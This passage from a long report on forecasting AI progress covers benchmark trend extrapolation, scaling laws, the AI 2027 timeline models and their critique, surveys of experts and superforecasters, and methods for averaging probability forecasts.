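A forecaster who extended the earlier trend of 8.3 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127.3 in April 2024 would have predicted about 141 for November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month, a score the trend would not have reached until June 2027, 19 months later. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the earlier slope runs from 6 to 11 points a year, but even at 11 the forecast would have been 9 points too low, because the interval does not account for a later change in the slope.

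The change in trend was hard to identify at the time. OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024 about four points above the old trend line, but the uncertainty in its score was large enough to explain the gap. In December, o1 was nine points above the line, clearly more than its margin of error. This could have been a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends, and progress turned out to be faster than he forecast.

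The date and size of the bend are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. Epoch AI also acknowledges that looking for a single break is a simplification, since the real acceleration may be more gradual. As *General capability* argues, the index's points may not be equal steps in ability. But growth in METR's horizons, which are measured in human working time, also sped up in 2024, by 40% on Epoch AI's estimate.

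### Testing the curves on later models

A curve that fits old data well may still forecast badly. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* therefore tested eight curves on models not used to fit them. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early releases, predicted the later ones, then added one more release to the fit and repeated. The main score was the average error on predictions up to six months ahead.

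Two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) and one for all other models, performed best on three measures: the main index, METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

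The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted its scores best, although only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers and companies can train directly on the results. A forecast of when AI will be able to do science or management shouldn't simply use their rate of improvement.

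This kind of test also makes the winning method look slightly better than it is, because Epoch AI knew in 2026 to give reasoning models a separate trend line, but a forecaster in early 2024 did not. Success at six months is also weak evidence about forecasts for 2030, because curves that are almost identical today could be far apart by then.

Epoch AI has since published a forecast that others can check. Its trend for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. The interval accounts for noise in the scores and the scatter of new models around the trend line. Its ten-point width equals almost nine months of progress, even though the forecast date is less than seven months after the last model in the fit. By mid-August 2026, the trend line had reached 164.5, but no model had beaten the 162.5 that Claude Fable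 5 scored in June. That gap is well within the interval, so it is weak evidence of a slowdown.

Progress may have sped up again. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it from the published report.

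Whether the speed-up appears depends partly on which models are included in the fit. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. If he is right, anyone fitting a line only to public releases is using outdated data.

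### Scaling laws

All these trends use the calendar, but time doesn't make a model better. A scaling law instead relates performance to what goes into the model, usually training compute. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and their loss measures how badly they predict it. Researchers have found that loss falls with compute *C* as a power law:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

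*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Researchers estimate *E*, *A* and α from smaller training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues left out *E* and found an α of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

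These curves can predict loss very well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very close.

But customers and governments care about tasks, and a model's loss doesn't determine its score on a task. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish the job about 5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90%. A small, smooth improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore look like a sudden new ability. OpenAI did predict GPT-4's success on a selection of coding problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But its report also described a task on which larger models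 had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In a broader test, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published results and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the scaling pattern.

Even with a perfect scaling law, a forecaster would need to predict how much compute companies will use before estimating a date. Outsiders often don't know how much compute companies have already used for the leading closed models. One can draw a smooth line through the seven models for which Costa had both compute figures and a METR time horizon, but he warns that the line can't show whether the gains came from compute, better algorithms, better data or longer reasoning. A forecaster needs to know which of these produced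 the gains because each could slow down at a different time.

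## Modelling the causes of progress

Some forecasters model each cause of progress separately. They estimate how fast companies will add computing power, improve their algorithms and hire researchers, and how much of the research AI will do itself. They then use these estimates to calculate when AI will reach a given capability threshold. Unlike a trend line, such a model can show how a chip shortage in 2028 would change that date, but it needs many more assumptions.

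### From inputs to dates

The forecaster writes equations that connect the inputs to the threshold. Most of the inputs aren't known exactly, so the forecaster gives each a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value from every range, solves the equations and records the date the threshold is reached, then repeats this several thousand times. If 30% of the runs reach the threshold by the end of 2027, the forecast is a 30% chance of reaching it by then.

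Two invented runs show how far apart the results can be. Both start in March 2025 with an AI whose 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. In the first run, the sampled values are a doubling time of six months and a required horizon of one working year. Reaching that horizon takes 13 doublings, so the AI reaches it in September 2031. In the second run, the sampled values are an initial doubling time of three months and a required horizon of one working month, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The AI reaches the required horizon in October 2026.

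Modellers often use lognormal ranges, in which a value five times the median is as likely as a value one fifth of it. The median is then the geometric mean of the two ends, so a range from one month to 1,200 years has a median of ten years. Running the simulation more times makes the final curve smoother but doesn't correct a bad range or a wrong equation.

### Anchors in the brain

In the oldest forecasts of this kind, researchers used the human brain to estimate how much computation AGI would need, then predicted when computers would provide it. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI, gives a short history of these predictions. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

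Those three counted the operations a brain performs each second. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain. She also allowed for better algorithms, which achieve the same ability with less computation. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms helps a developer about as much as doubling the hardware, and forecasters call the combined quantity effective compute. The report gave a median of 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040.

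Tom Davidson's later model kept her way of estimating the requirement and added a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research as it automates more of the work. It originally gave a date of 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with updated figures the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Moravec's first predicted date was wrong, and the other dates predicted with the brain-based method have not yet arrived. AI Futures Project thinks the method has a surprisingly good track record, but that judgement depends on the assumption that AGI will arrive roughly when the group expects it.

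### The models behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the same group published in April 2025, is a story about AI automating its own development. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland, Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) built two models to support the story's date. The models forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does the coding work of the best engineer at a leading AI company 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its compute.

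The simpler model extends METR's time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. These were its main inputs, with 80% intervals in brackets:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes, no range | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgement, from measured rates of 2.5 to 7 months |
| Horizon needed, Lifland | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Guess |
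| Horizon needed, Jurkovic | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Guess |
| Chance that doublings get faster | Lifland 45%, Jurkovic 40% | Guess |
| How much faster, per doubling | 10%, no range | Guess |
| Extra time to become cheap and fast | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Price trends, then a rough adjustment |
| Companies' lead over public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Guess |

The horizons are measured in working time, so ten years is 20,000 hours. Lifland thought that real work at an AI company would require a horizon of about six months, and raised this to ten years to allow for METR's tasks and testers. Jurkovic's horizon is 80 times shorter than Lifland's ten years. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's blog later calculated that an engineer who programs for a quarter of a 40-year career does only ten years of programming, so Lifland's superhuman coder would have to do as much programming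 in one task as that engineer does in a whole career.

Lifland trusted the second model, benchmarks-and-gaps, more. It starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks for which people had up to eight hours. Lifland and his co-authors fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, using a guessed ceiling, and the curve reached the level of the best humans in 2026. The simulation used a range of dates supplied by each forecaster rather than taking the date directly from the curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

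The model then adds the time needed to get from RE-Bench to real work. These are the forecasters' median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to the company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
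| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland is unusually candid about how he arrived at six months for feedback. He guessed that taking away one kind of feedback would add 1 to 18 months, that this was 5% to 50% of the full difficulty, and that earlier progress would already have covered 50% to 90% of it. He asked o3-mini, a language model, to combine these guesses, and used the resulting range of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed roughly right to him.

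Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch used the same model structure but different guesses. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which sets out FutureSearch's dissent, says that it is hard to consider every factor when forecasting within a fixed framework. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to beyond 2050, so his model was far less precise than the title *AI 2027* suggests.

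### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Growth is called superexponential when the doublings themselves speed up. Suppose the first doubling takes a time *d*, and each later one takes a fraction *r* less time than the one before. The time for *n* doublings is then:

$$T_n = d + d(1-r) + \dots + d(1-r)^{n-1} = \frac{d\,\bigl(1-(1-r)^n\bigr)}{r}$$

As *n* grows, the term (1 − *r*)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches *d*/*r*. With *d* at 4.5 months and *r* at 10%, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. If the 45 months start in March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

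The starting horizon doesn't appear in *d*/*r*. The next table applies this formula to both forecasters' requirements and to an absurdly weak AI with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The table leaves out the model's other adjustments.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Time at a constant 4.5 months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
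| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52.1 | 234 months | just under 45 months |

A starting horizon 60 billion times lower delays the forecast date by more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months if the doublings speed up. With the speed-up, Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the required horizon also shifts the date by only about eight months, down from 28.

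The result depends heavily on *r* instead. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the limit is 90 months; at 20% less, it is 22.5 months. Nobody had measured *r*, and the first version of the model used 10% in every superexponential run.

### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of these models, much of which thezvi quotes in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. titotal thought it "crazy" to fix *r* at 10% with no range or explanation. When someone ran the simulation with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, it still gave a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025.

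thezvi agreed that this exposed a fault, and that nearly every input should have been more uncertain. But he noted that greater uncertainty makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. He also thought that a model meant for an AI with a 15-minute horizon could be useful even if it broke down at 15 nanoseconds.

The forecasters replied at length in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, arguing that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling time. With *r* at 10%, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling, and the infinite horizon would be 163 years away. This answers the nanosecond objection, but it doesn't show that *r* is 10%, or that the doublings speed up at all.

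Two arguments have been made for expecting AI time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. The first is that METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, so an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. The second is that long tasks rely on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than doubling it from one minute to two, which may require new specialist knowledge.

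Both arguments are reasons to think the curve bends eventually, but a forecast for 2027 depends on whether it bends soon. The reply concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the limit. Lifland's intuition was that the bend becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, later than in his formula. He tried other formulas but found none that was as simple and fitted his intuition better, so he kept the old one with a median *r* of 8%. Using that median in the original model would have moved the infinite horizon back by 11 months.

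titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past, and it matched badly. The main cause was a bug. The model includes a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, which in Lifland's version rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the parts above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Run backwards, the faulty version produced multipliers below 1, as if earlier AI had slowed research down.

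Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit past time horizons much better, though the forecasters admit that this was largely luck, since they hadn't tested the fit before publishing. They give little weight to the oldest measurements, which leaves even fewer points to test the curve against.

titotal also objected that the model had too many parts for so little data, and that many different curves fit that data. The forecasters agreed about the curves but defended the extra parts, saying they would otherwise have to account for the same factors by intuition, which nobody else could inspect. The bug supports this defence to some extent, because titotal could find it only in published code. But a reader can't tell from the output which parts matter. titotal complained that the RE-Bench stage served no purpose, and the forecasters largely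 agreed, blamed a lack of time and dropped it from their next model.

The two sides still disagree about whether anyone should act on such a model. titotal wants strong theoretical reasons or a demonstrated fit to data before people base life decisions on one. Lifland replies, as other defenders of forecasting do, that decisions imply an estimate anyway. His example is going to law school, which makes less sense if AGI is coming soon. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* also agrees with titotal about the technical errors, but not about what follows from them. Lifland's example shows that a person needs some estimate, but not that 300 lines of guesses produce a better one than a rough attempt made in an afternoon. Only a record of forecasts from both methods could settle that.

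### New data or new equations

Lifland had revised both models before the critique appeared. A reader, Peter Johnson, had suggested or inspired all the changes, which moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change added 13 months by assuming stronger diminishing returns to research, so that each doubling of total effort brings the same amount of progress. The bug fix then moved the median to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, mostly because of readers' close scrutiny of the model.

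The AI Futures Model replaced both versions in December 2025. It still extends METR's trend, but the time horizon now depends on effective compute rather than directly on the date. The horizon grows more slowly if companies run short of chips or money, and faster if AI does more of the research. The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, which could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The second covers "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and ends when AI matches the best human researcher. In the last stage, AI improves itself without human help, but experiments still need compute, so in some runs the improvement tapers off.

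With every input at its median, the new model predicted full automation of coding in 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 for the old models. AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and says such improvements changed its views more than new evidence did. Lifland's full simulation gave a median of late 2030. He set his own forecast later, at mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and a possible shortage of training data.

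He had made the same kind of allowance in April 2025, when he forecast a superhuman coder in 2030 although his preferred model gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 was the better forecast. That supports adding time for model error, but he based that judgement on a newer model, since no superhuman coder had yet been built.

Several newspapers reported the December dates as a long delay to a prediction of doom in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that the newspapers had compared two different statistics. The group had called 2027 the most likely single year, but its medians were already later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year usually comes before the median. In Lifland's first time-horizon model, the most likely year was 2026 and the median was August 2027.

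The same post lists Lifland's medians for AGI and his reasons for changing them:

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Stated reason | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2050, from 2060 | He had underestimated progress on two benchmarks | Data |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He forgets exactly; probably faster progress than expected | Unclear |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people with earlier dates | Other people |
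| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the AI 2027 model, and high RE-Bench scores | Both |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Results from the two finished models | Modelling |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and signs that AI could slow programmers down | Both |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model | Modelling |

He can't fully explain the biggest drop in the table, which is 12 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group's forecasting with him, has moved even further. His median was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument had convinced him, but he suspected it convinced him only because recent events had already shaped his intuitions. In cases like this, it is hard to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the modelling.

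New evidence mattered more in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The evidence included AI companies' revenue and a comparison with the *AI 2027* story, in which events seemed to be moving at about 65% of the story's speed. In the story, a superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028.

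These revisions returned both men's forecasts to the years they had given for a superhuman coder in April 2025, which were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland, though the milestones differ somewhat. The model had changed almost completely between the two sets of forecasts. An outsider who had planned around the December dates would have had to shift those plans by about a year and a half within four months.

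An August 2026 update made the dates slightly earlier. AI Futures Project was somewhat more confident in them because it thought its modelling and evidence had both improved. The original AI Futures Model had relied on METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the forecasters had said that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up people's coding could also change their forecast.

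Even with a shared model, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were two years apart in April. They disagree about several inputs, but Lifland guessed in a comment on AI Futures Project's blog that the biggest difference outside the model was "pure vibes". Kokotajlo feels that coding agents are progressing towards an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that progress is slower.

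## Collecting and combining judgements

Two people using the same forecasting model can reach dates two years apart because their intuitions differ, so it makes sense to ask more people. Researchers do this with surveys, tournaments and standing panels, then combine the answers into one date or percentage. The result depends on whom they ask, how they word the question and how they average the answers, and any of these can change it more than a year of news about AI.

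### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Katja Grace has led all four rounds, inviting people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The latest results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the respondents answered in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, gives the main numbers, and the table compares them with those of the previous round.

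| Question | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance that all occupations can be automated | 2116 | 2098 |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, median | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The first question, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* quotes it, is about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. It is hard to see which occupation such machines couldn't do, yet the date for the second question is 56 years later. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no respondent contradicted themselves. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

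Answers about extinction are just as sensitive to wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advances, and the median was 5%. They asked others only about cases in which humans fail to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%, although the second outcome is part of the first. The general question also has no deadline, so the 5% figure, the most quoted in the series, is not strictly a complete forecast. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea.

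When AI Impacts asks people to forecast dates, it asks some for the year by which an event reaches a given probability and others for the probability that it happens by a given year. Sarma and colleagues find that this kind of difference in framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

The published date also depends on curve-fitting. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the analyst must fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then aggregate the curves, and that both steps need judgement. Suppose one person is sure that the machines will arrive in 2030 and another is sure of 2090. Averaging their dates gives 2060, which both think is wrong. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve that jumps to 50% in 2030 and stays there until 2090.

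AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for the latest round and got 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Across all versions of the extinction question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. With about 1,500 answers, the usual margin of error is only 2.5 points either way, but it applies only if the people who didn't answer think like those who did. The true share could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the people who didn't answer would have given 10% or more, to about 95%, if all of them would have.

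In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare had responded at similar rates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the survey's robustness. Still, nobody can check whether the people who didn't respond hold different opinions from those who did. Researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants.

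Asking a different group can have a much bigger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard an adapted version of the extinction question. The median answer was around 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and more than two years had passed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from asking a different group.

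### Experts against superforecasters

Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasting, which most AI researchers lack, but most superforecasters know less about AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought the two groups together to see whether they would agree after hearing each other's arguments.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts, since the accuracy of forecasts about 2100 could not be judged in time to reward it.

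The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Estimates varied far more within each group than between the two medians. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and most of the AI experts' estimates are spread between 0.1% and near certainty.

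Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. In the discussion below the announcement, several participants blamed the format. People argued through written comments, in teams of about a dozen with mostly anonymous usernames. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning by then. Another commenter pointed to the dropout rate (51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters) and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and AI risk is a major concern in that movement. So the 3% may not represent the view of AI experts in general.

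In the tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons too. Perhaps they had noticed something that makes all three more dangerous, but they may simply have thought the world was more fragile in general.

A related survey of the public suggests that the answer format can affect estimates more than anything else. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5% when people were asked for a percentage, but one in 30 million when they were asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events for comparison. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected. That seems right, but a commenter replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink a lot and still be enormous.

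The institute studied this disagreement further with 22 people in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Those concerned about AI, all domain experts, gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. Both sides therefore expected to still disagree in 2030, almost regardless of what happened before then.

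The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause severe harm such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their dispute was evidently about how soon such harm would occur.

### A panel that keeps answering

Surveys run every year or two go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters every month. About 1,400 members of the public also take part (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, a change in the median is less likely to come from a change in who responded.

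From 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

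The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is not the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Someone who held both median views, an 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

LEAP also asked when AI would reach the threshold described at the start of this report, completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. METR's trend would reach the threshold by August 2027 even at its slowest rate, so all three groups expected the trend to slow, or at least didn't trust it.

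Letting the panel decide whether AGI exists avoids the need for a perfect test, but it means that panellists are forecasting one another's opinions. In an early wave, LEAP asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute's report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that the panel will split 23 to 77 would answer 23% while giving "rapid" almost no chance of winning a majority. Another who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" would give the same answer. The institute corrected the wording after a critique in which titotal played a part, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records.

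In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. MIT FutureTech ran one with 272 experts. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that over three rounds they judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Here a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than extinction.

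The researchers warned against combining the 18 numbers because the categories overlap, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). If each risk were 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if all 18 categories described the same catastrophe.

### Three ways to average

Even when everyone answers the same question, someone has to choose how to combine the answers. Suppose three forecasters give 0.25%, 3% and 12% for the same catastrophe by the same date. Their mean is 5.1% and their median is 3%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The rule turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability:

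$$o = \sqrt[3]{o_1 \times o_2 \times o_3}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

Three judgements of about 0.25%, 3% and 12% have a mean of about 5%. Expressed as odds, they are about 0.0025, 0.031 and 0.136. The cube root of the product of these odds is 0.022, which gives a probability of 2.1%. A government could therefore announce 2% or 5% from the same judgements, depending on how it combined them.

The rules differ most in how extreme answers affect their results. In the second row below, the lowest forecast is a hundred times lower, and in the third, the highest rises to 50%.

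| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25%, 3%, 12% | 5.1% | 3% | 2.1% |
| 0.0025%, 3%, 12% | 5.0% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 0.25%, 3%, 50% | 17.8% | 3% | 4.1% |

The mean is correct for someone who believes that one of the three forecasters is right but has no idea which. It barely changes if the most sceptical forecaster says one in 40,000 instead of one in 400, but a single worried forecaster can raise it a lot. This is why the AI Impacts survey has a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%.

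The median suits someone who suspects that the extreme answers are mistakes or jokes, but it ignores those answers even when they are well informed. In the table, for example, the median forecaster could be the only one who hadn't read anything about the subject.

Taking the geometric mean of odds makes sense if each forecast is a noisy reading of the same evidence, and a forecaster is as likely to give twice the correct odds as half. If news leads every forecaster to double their odds, the pooled odds also double. But one very low estimate can greatly lower the result, and a single answer of 0% makes it 0%. Some researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered 0%, so an analyst would have to drop those answers or replace them with an arbitrary small number.

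All three rules can fail when forecasters know different things. Suppose three people start from the same 10%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each now says 18%, and all three rules give 18%. Someone who had all three pieces of evidence would double the odds three times and say 47%. If the three people had all read the same article, 18% would be right. An analyst can't tell which case it is from the percentages alone, which is a good reason to collect people's arguments along with their numbers.

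### Errors that averaging keeps

Averaging helps because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. It doesn't help with an error that everyone makes. If each forecast has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* forecasts has an error with variance:

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

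As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not change. With a correlation of only 0.25, the average of 1,580 respondents' forecasts is about as accurate as the average of four independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation for AI forecasts, but it is unlikely to be small when the forecasters read the same papers, use the same chatbots and look at the same METR chart.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports an extreme case. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts extinction question, five times at each setting. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of human researchers in the 2023 survey fell between 0% and 70%. The mean of the 1,321 researchers' answers has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The models' mean of 10.2% would have a margin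 of about 0.6 points if their 241 answers were independent.

The models are not independent, as Kauk says. They probably echo their training data, which include published expert polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher or lower on average. They might be converging on the truth, but shared training data would produce the same pattern.

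Different forecasting methods aren't fully independent either. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts of AGI from surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved earlier, and that this agreement across independent methods strengthens the signal. The agreement does strengthen it somewhat, because a bug in one model wouldn't directly change survey answers. But the people who answer surveys read about the models, and the modellers read the surveys and, by Lifland's own account, are swayed by the people around them.

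### Machine forecasters

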